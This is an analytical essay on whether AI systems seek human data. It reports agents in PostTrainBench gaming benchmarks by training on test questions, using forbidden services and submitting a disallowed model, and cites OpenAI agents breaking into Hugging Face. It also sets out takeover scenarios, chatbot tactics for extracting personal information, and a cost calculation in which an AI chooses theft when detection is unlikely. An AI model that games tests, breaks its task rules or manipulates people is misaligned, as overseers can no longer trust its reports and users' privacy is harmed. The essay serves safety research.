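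The experiment paired each of four base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 combinations. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice. For each combination, the agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access. It received no training data or starter code. It could choose any data and training method, but it could not train on the benchmark's own questions or submit a different model.

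The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of each benchmark is proportional to:

1 / (score of the developers' own post-trained models − score of the base models)

The gap between the two is about 28 points on GPQA, a science benchmark, and about 84 on BFCL, which tests the use of software tools. A point on GPQA therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

The best agent in the March 2026 paper used Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 23.2%, while the developers' own models scored 51.1%. Newer agents have done better. The table combines these results with later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system designed for this task.

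| Models tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models without further training | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Base models post-trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| By Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| By Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| By Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| By GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| By TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| Developers' own post-trained models | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, and TrainExplorer closed 72%. The comparison favors the agents in one way, because they trained a separate model for each benchmark, while the developers had to make a single general-purpose model. But the developers used far more computing power.

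The second row shows that some of the early improvement was superficial. A few examples in the prompt raised the base models' score to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often know the answer but give it in the wrong format. A small dataset can correct this, so the early scores are weak evidence of whether agents can find data that teaches a model something new.

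### How the agents chose their data

In one run, the agent, Opus 4.5, had to improve a model's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. It searched the web for a public dataset of coding exercises and wrote a filter to remove those that matched the test, which left 203,178 examples.

Training on all of them would have taken about 15 hours, and the run timed out after almost six. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, and the model solved 29% of the test problems it tried. With 30,000 examples and two passes through them, the model solved 37%. In the end the agent used about 15% of the data it had collected.

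In PostTrainBench, public data was free and computing time was scarce. The agent left data unused when it had no time to train on it, as the theory of the value of information would predict. The test can't measure how much an agent would give up to get more data, because the data was free and agents couldn't trade computing time for it.

Agents also put much more effort into data than into learning methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only agents based on Claude models used reinforcement learning, and only after fine-tuning. When a result was poor, agents usually prepared the data differently or adjusted the training settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training program for each task.

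The agents may rely on data out of habit rather than because they prefer it to better ways to learn. Rank and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is common on the internet, and therefore in the text the agents learned from. To break the habit, TrainExplorer gives its agents a library of over 300 research papers and makes them change one part of the training process at a time. It switched to a different strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the standard Claude Code agent. With the same language model, GLM-5.2, it also scored 7.3 points higher. The agents therefore relied on data partly because they had not considered the alternatives.

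The agents also stopped working on their models early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped after two or three of the ten hours they were allowed. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often finished in less than ten. An agent with a strong drive to gather data and improve its model would have used the remaining time, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps testing its paperclips for as long as it has resources to spare.

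### Where the agents broke the rules

An AI judge examined each run's code and data for cheating. If it found any, the run received the base model's score. In a group of newer agents, the judge flagged five for contamination, a total of 23 times. Contamination means training on the test or on material derived from it, and Rank and colleagues describe four kinds.

| Kind of contamination | Example |
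|---|---|
| Training directly on the test | MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeating them ten times |
| Writing test questions into the training program | Opus 4.6 included questions from BFCL with their correct answers |
| Writing new examples to fit the test | Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria for the health benchmark and wrote examples to match |
| Using a dataset that contains test problems | Opus 4.6 used a public coding dataset that included problems derived from HumanEval |

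Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of the 23 flags over its 84 runs. Eight of its flags concerned HumanEval. If each flag belongs to a different run, it broke the rules in 8 of its 12 HumanEval runs but in only 4 of its other 72. A general tendency to seek more data is unlikely to explain this difference, because it should have appeared on every benchmark.

The results from Rank and colleagues only weakly support their suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and received no flags. Opus 4.6 had more chances to cheat than some of the others because it attempted each combination three times. Kimi K2.5 had only 28 runs but cheated on four different benchmarks, so it may have broken the rules just as often.

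Some contamination was probably accidental. The public copy of BFCL has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, one of the agents tested earlier, often failed to notice this and trained three of the four base models on them. The judge can also miss contamination or flag it wrongly, so the counts are approximate.

One agent was recorded using OpenAI's models to make training data, which its instructions prohibited. Agents could use these models only to grade some of the benchmarks. The agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, was training a model for creative writing. After about two and a half hours, it noted that it couldn't use OpenAI's models to write examples and looked for public datasets instead. The models it trained kept producing garbled text, and around the seventh hour it used OpenAI's models to write examples anyway. By then the rule had probably dropped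 out of the part of the conversation the agent could still see, so it may have forgotten the rule rather than decided to break it.

In another run, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after several failures and submitted a model that the developers had already post-trained. This required no new data, but it broke the rule against submitting a different model.

### What the agents were trying to get

PostTrainBench shows that agents with a model to train will look for data without detailed instructions, and will sometimes take data they are not allowed to use. This matches part of claim 3. But people told the agents to improve a model, and the agents were not training their own successors. They looked for data as part of that task, so the result doesn't show that an agent would choose such a goal for itself.

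The data they took also gives little support to claim 4. People wrote many of the test questions, so the questions are human data in a broad sense, but they were valuable to the agents because they determined the score. The 448 GPQA questions were few compared with the 203,178 coding exercises that Opus 4.5 found legally. This behaviour fits Turchin's example of a password better than it fits a vast search for data. The forbidden service supplied machine-written text, and none of the reported violations involved personal records.

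In a more serious incident with a similar motive, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the world's public AI datasets, in July 2026. METR later judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored.

### Proposals for agents that seek data

Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* that current agents depend too heavily on data that someone has prepared for them. They propose "data-savvy" agents that would notice what they don't know and find it out on their own initiative by searching the web, extracting information from databases, running experiments or asking people.

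They distinguish this from retrieval, in which a language model looks up documents in an existing collection. A data-savvy agent would have to find the sources first. It might negotiate access to a restricted dataset, combine records in incompatible formats, or decide that a source costs too much. To trace pollution, for example, it might need satellite images, readings from ground sensors and reports that different agencies publish in different ways.

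It also differs from active learning, an older method in which a system chooses the most useful examples for people to label. Active learning usually assumes that the system has access to all the unlabelled examples. Seedat and colleagues think finding those examples is often the harder problem.

Their medical example shows why an agent might need to ask someone. An agent analysing hospital records finds that some blood pressure readings are missing and fills the gaps with the population average. But the gaps are related to how ill the patients are, so the agent underestimates their risk of dying. More computing power wouldn't correct the mistake if the records didn't show why the readings were missing, but a doctor or nurse might be able to explain why in a sentence.

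An agent of this kind would seek human data more often than today's agents but might need less of it, because one question to a nurse could replace a search through thousands of records. Seedat and colleagues also want agents to judge when to interrupt an expert, which would discourage them from asking for data they don't need.

One of their recommendations is that agents recognise when a source has become inaccessible and look for another way to reach the data, such as logging in through an official interface. This is useful when a website has changed its layout, but it could become a way around the owner's decision if they have deliberately withdrawn access, so such an agent's behaviour would be harder to interpret. The proposal is meant to start a discussion and doesn't include a working system, so there is no evidence yet of how often agents would try to get around a refusal.

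### A test for a drive that nobody assigned

There is direct evidence that companies have an incentive to collect human data. Meta stated in writing why it wanted its employees' data, and AI companies pay experts to produce more data. There is no comparable evidence that AI systems seek human data except as part of a task. A test for this would have to give an agent the chance to collect data that its task didn't require.

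Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a scheduling program on a computer that also holds an unrelated archive. In half of the runs, the archive contains detailed records of 100,000 invented people, and in the other half it contains an equally large set of readings from water pumps. The agent can copy the archive into its own storage, but this uses some of the time it has for the task. The instructions don't mention copying.

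The researchers would also vary whether the data could be useful later. They would tell half of the agents in each group that their storage will remain available for future tasks, and the other half that it will be erased when they finish. An agent that collects data only as a means to other goals should have no reason to fill storage that is about to be erased.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
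|---|---|
| Agents rarely copy either archive | No sign of a drive to collect data |
| They copy both archives equally often, even when the storage will be erased | A habit of copying files |
| They copy both equally often, but only when they can keep the data | An instrumental interest in data, as claim 3 predicts |
| They copy the human records more often, but only when they can keep them | An instrumental interest in human data, as claims 3 and 4 predict |
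| They copy the human records more often, even when the storage will be erased | A preference for human data itself, like the AI that kept collecting useless keys |

The test wouldn't be expensive. Suppose agents copy an archive by accident in 5% of runs, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They would need about 140 runs in each of the four groups, or 560 in total. The PostTrainBench run in which Opus 4.5 collected coding exercises cost $4.62 in language model fees. At that price, 560 runs would cost about $2,600.

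If agents preferred the human records, the researchers could repeat the test with an explicit ban on copying them. If an agent then looked for another way to get the records, that would be much stronger evidence of a drive than copying an unprotected file. The ban would have to stay visible to the agent throughout the run, to avoid the uncertainty about what GPT-5.1 Codex Max remembered. The file names would also have to be accurate, unlike the label on the BFCL questions.

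The researchers would still need to find out where the preference came from. A developer that followed Seedat and colleagues' proposal might reward an agent for collecting data, and the agent might keep collecting it when nobody had asked. Comparing the model before and after that training would show whether the training had created the preference.

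## What a search for human data would mean for people

If a test revealed a drive to collect human data, the danger to people would depend on how the system collected it. The table lists six ways to do this, from harmless to catastrophic, and what would have to be true for a system to use each one.

| Way of getting data | Goals | Power | Price of lawful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying it with consent | Almost any | Money, or an owner willing to spend it | Lower than the data's value |
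| Using what its owner already holds | No objection to using data for a new purpose | Access to the owner's files | Close to zero, so even data of little value is worth using |
| Persuading people to disclose more | Willingness to hide why it is asking | Conversations with many people | Higher than the cost of asking |
| Watching people without consent | Indifference to privacy | Control of phones, cameras or software | Higher than the cost of surveillance, or people refuse to sell |
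| Breaking into records | Willingness to break laws and instructions | Hacking skill and a good chance of escaping notice | Higher than the expected cost of an attack |
| Controlling people in order to study them | Almost no weight on people's welfare | Enough to defeat governments | No volunteer would supply the data, and nothing else could replace it |

Suppose a system could buy health records from 100,000 people with diabetes for $200 each, or $20 million in total. Breaking into hospital computers to steal the records would cost $100,000, but if the developer noticed, it would shut the system down, which the system counts as a $1 billion loss. If the chance of detection is 5%, the attack's expected cost is about $50 million, so a system that only minimizes cost buys the records. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost is about $10 million, so it steals them.

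A law that makes health records harder to buy would lead a law-abiding system to collect fewer of them, but it would give a system that ignores the law more reason to steal them, unless theft also became easier to detect.

### From asking to coercion

A system may not need to buy or steal human data if its owner runs a chatbot. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which users often revealed private medical records and payslips. Those users wanted help with a problem and may not have expected anyone to use their messages for something else.

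Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could get people to reveal more. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that differed in their instructions and underlying model. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, some openly asked for personal information, and others gave a useful answer before each request. A fourth group also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

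Chatbots instructed to collect personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The sympathetic approach was among the most effective, yet people saw it as almost as safe as an ordinary chatbot. The models would have refused if plainly told to collect the information, so the researchers told them to play a role such as a detective. The researchers set this aim, but the trial shows that a system with such an aim could pursue it through friendly conversation.

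An AI system would have to do more than talk to people to watch them or break into records. Meta could record its staff because it controlled their computers, but an AI system acting alone would first have to gain control of someone's devices. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, though not to get personal records.

An AI system might have reason to control people because experiments can reveal things that observation can't. Diabetes patients who walk a lot may have better blood sugar because walking helps, or because healthier people walk more. A trial that randomly assigns people to walk or not can separate the two explanations. But volunteers join such trials for modest pay. A system would have a reason to use force only for experiments that nobody would accept, such as withholding insulin, and only if tissue samples or simulations couldn't provide the same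 information. A system able to overpower governments would probably also be good at learning from little data, so it might have less need for such experiments by the time it could force people into them.

### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

Even without training on human data, a system could use it to decide whom to approach, what to offer and which objections to expect. Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other use of this data.

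AI systems are already very persuasive in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for policies such as those debated in UK politics. The models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, compared with about 21p for talking to Claude Opus 4.6.

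The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from supplying more information than a person can type, rather than from knowing the listener better. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did.

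The earlier paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal data makes models more persuasive, in three experiments with 76,977 people. Some models received a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others used training data that also included facts such as age and party affiliation. Personal data made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. By comparison, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

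Data on how people in general respond helped more. The same team trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. Open-source models that wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction became 2.32 points more persuasive, over five times the gain from personal data. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points. A system trying to influence people might therefore gain more from a large archive of conversations and their results than from a detailed file on each person. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because someone could use them to train such a system.

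The best-known evidence that personal data helps AI persuade people has become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave some debaters six facts about their opponent, including age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of increasing its opponent's agreement than human debaters without them, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of using GPT-4. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The estimated gain in odds from the facts is 49%, with a 95% range from a 3% loss to a 128% gain.

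Other results on personalised persuasion are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to traits such as personality and political orientation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals beat generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a system with inaccurate data about people might be more persuasive without using it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation by language models.

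More data about a person can also make predictions worse. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which comments would succeed on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that change their mind. The posters had written an average of 784 earlier posts and comments. A system that learned which of these to read, and how to summarise them, raised one model's F1 score, which penalises both missed successes and false alarms, from 33% to 47%. But the model's chance of ranking a successful comment above an unsuccessful one rose only from 65% to 68%. Simpler ways of using the history cut another model's F1 score from 25% to between 8% and 13%.

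Most of these experiments gave the AI a few facts about a stranger and measured the effect of a message or a short conversation. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to talk with the same person over several years and keep records of the person's trust, the strategies that worked and how the person negotiates. Short trials can't measure how much such records would add to the effect.

The trials also don't measure how much data helps in choosing whom to persuade. Suppose a system needs one employee to give it access to a database and can ask ten people before anyone becomes suspicious. If 2% of employees would agree, asking ten at random gives it an 18% chance of success. If personal records let it find ten employees who each have a 10% chance of agreeing, its chance rises to 65%, even if it sends everyone the same message.

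A system trying to change behaviour would need data on what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 points, but found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Effects on opinion also fade. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the 2026 debates, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Fading would matter in an election campaign, but it would matter less to an attacker who needs an employee to hand over a password only once.

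### The argument that AI would keep people as a source of data

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that an AI interested in information would protect humanity. In 2023 Elon Musk said that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). A version of this argument that doesn't depend on curiosity has five steps.

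1. A system with almost any large goal benefits from predicting the world better.
2. It can't learn everything from its own simulations, because they only work out the consequences of what it already knows.
3. Outside sources of rich patterns are rare. Most of the universe is empty space, gas and rock, while human civilisation keeps producing new inventions, conflicts and ideas.
4. Destroying humanity would permanently remove this source, perhaps before the system knew what it would later need.
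5. Interfering with people would contaminate the data, so the system would leave them largely alone.

*AI Needs Us?*, an online essay, supports the second step by comparing an AI's model of humanity to a map, which always leaves out some of the territory. It argues that human society may be computationally irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to let it run. Small differences can also grow quickly. To predict a snooker ball's path after nine collisions, for example, you would have to account for the gravity of a person standing by the table.

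*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) adds that a system relying on its own measures of success could lose track of what those measures were meant to capture. People would act as an outside check because the system doesn't fully determine their behavior.

Unpredictability alone is a poor reason for an AI to keep people. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* objected that an AI seeking maximal learning would also have to compute digits of pi forever. The essay's author replied that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects. But the essay defines complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and by that measure random noise is as complex as data can be. A radioactive rock could supply it with fewer resources than a city. The argument for keeping people works only if they produce patterns that are both learnable and useful for the system's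 goals.

### Whether free people would be the best source

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that being useful to an AI wouldn't keep people free or healthy. They imagine an AI that values symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could build far more symmetrical things from the same atoms. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. Similarly, chickens were the most efficient source of eggs people had, but they ended up in factory farms.

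The comparison works less well for information, because a caged hen still lays eggs but caged people wouldn't show how a free society behaves. Bees may be a closer comparison, since they have to fly between flowers to pollinate them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses bees to argue that an AI might look after people who provided a benefit that was hard to replace.

But even an AI searching for data about free people wouldn't need all 8 billion of them, or need them to be happy, since wars and famines are informative too. Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a fake sky, like the hero of *The Truman Show*. Such people would be free in their daily lives until the experiment ended.

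In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could get more varied advice by designing many kinds of AI minds than by asking people. This is a good reply if the AI wants diversity, but a weaker one if it wants to know about humans, since studying AI minds wouldn't tell it what a human would do.

### Whether records and copies could replace living people

An AI might also keep information about people without keeping them alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve human brains, store a digital record of how our atoms were arranged, or occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting. By running a copy, the AI might get answers to questions that nobody had thought to ask, which it couldn't get from a record.

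The power needed to run copies of people depends on how detailed the copies have to be, which nobody knows. Suppose simulating one person takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a chip can do that many on 700 watts, roughly as Nvidia's H100 does. Simulating 8 billion people would take 5.6 terawatts, a little over a quarter of the power humanity uses now. If each simulation needed a thousand times as many calculations, the total would be 5,600 terawatts, much more than keeping living people would take.

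However, an AI studying human behaviour could simulate a sample of people. Even at the higher figure, simulating 10,000 people would take 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Better chips would reduce the power needed, and the AI could pause the simulation or rerun it from any point. The AI could make useful predictions without simulating every atom, which might remain impossible. Watching real people wouldn't overcome irreducibility either, because the AI would learn what they do only after they had done it.

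The AI would still need some real people to check that its simulations were accurate. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* thought the AI would stop needing them once it had succeeded. If human culture kept changing, the AI might have to repeat the check, but a small population might be enough.

*AI Needs Us?* raises the possibility that accurate simulations of people would be conscious. If so, switching them off would amount to killing people. This concern would restrain only an AI that cared about such deaths, and that AI would already have a reason not to kill living people.

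### How long people would stay informative

An older objection from online debates is that a single generation of people might supply all the data an AI needs. Eight billion people who are awake for 16 hours a day live through about 1.4 quadrillion such hours in 30 years, over two billion times the 600,000 hours that Davidson's plan would collect for one job.

*AI Needs Us?* points out that rare events can be critical in complex systems, and one generation could miss them. An event that happens once a century on average has only about a 26% chance of occurring in any 30-year period. History books and simulations could fill some of the gaps, but people might still have something to teach.

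How useful new human data is to an AI depends on what it would use the data for. A system that serves people, trades with them or competes with them would keep needing fresh data about them. If it got rid of them, it would no longer face the decisions that required the data. An AI that is more willing to kill people may therefore have less use for the data that only living people can supply.

Human data might still help with other decisions. A commenter on the same essay suggested that an AI could study humanity to predict other AIs it might meet in space and the civilisations that built them. This could justify a long research project, but the AI would have to weigh each extra year of it against studying other life, designing new minds or building more telescopes.

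Preserving humanity could take so few resources that even a small benefit would justify it. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. But an AI that had not yet left Earth would give up much more, and people might still be able to switch it off. The AI's need for human data would therefore protect people least in this early period.

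An AI might also spare people for reasons that don't depend on their being a good source of data. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI might care slightly about humanity, perhaps because it trained on human data, and that this would be enough if saving us took a trivial share of its resources. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that an AI might spare its makers because aliens or other future observers could exist.

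### What a desire for data adds to the usual risk

An AI system that seeks human data has a reason to learn about people themselves, especially those with unusual skills, illnesses or access to secrets. In the usual account of resource-seeking AI, a system harms people by taking the energy, land and matter they depend on. It could build solar panels on a field without any information about the farmer.

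Harm from a search for human data could also begin much earlier than harm from a search for energy. A system would have to be extremely powerful to take enough energy to threaten human survival, but Zhan and colleagues got people to reveal personal information using models, some of them with files smaller than 20 gigabytes.

Unlike using energy, copying data leaves the original in place. An AI system and a hospital can use the same records, so they have less reason to compete for them. But the patients may never find out that someone has copied their records, and nobody can take back what the system has learned.

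An AI that could overpower people and cared little about their welfare would be dangerous even if it had no interest in data. A desire for data doesn't explain how an AI would gain that power or why it would give people's welfare so little weight. If such an AI valued people as a source of data, it would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but only under conditions that produced the data it wanted.
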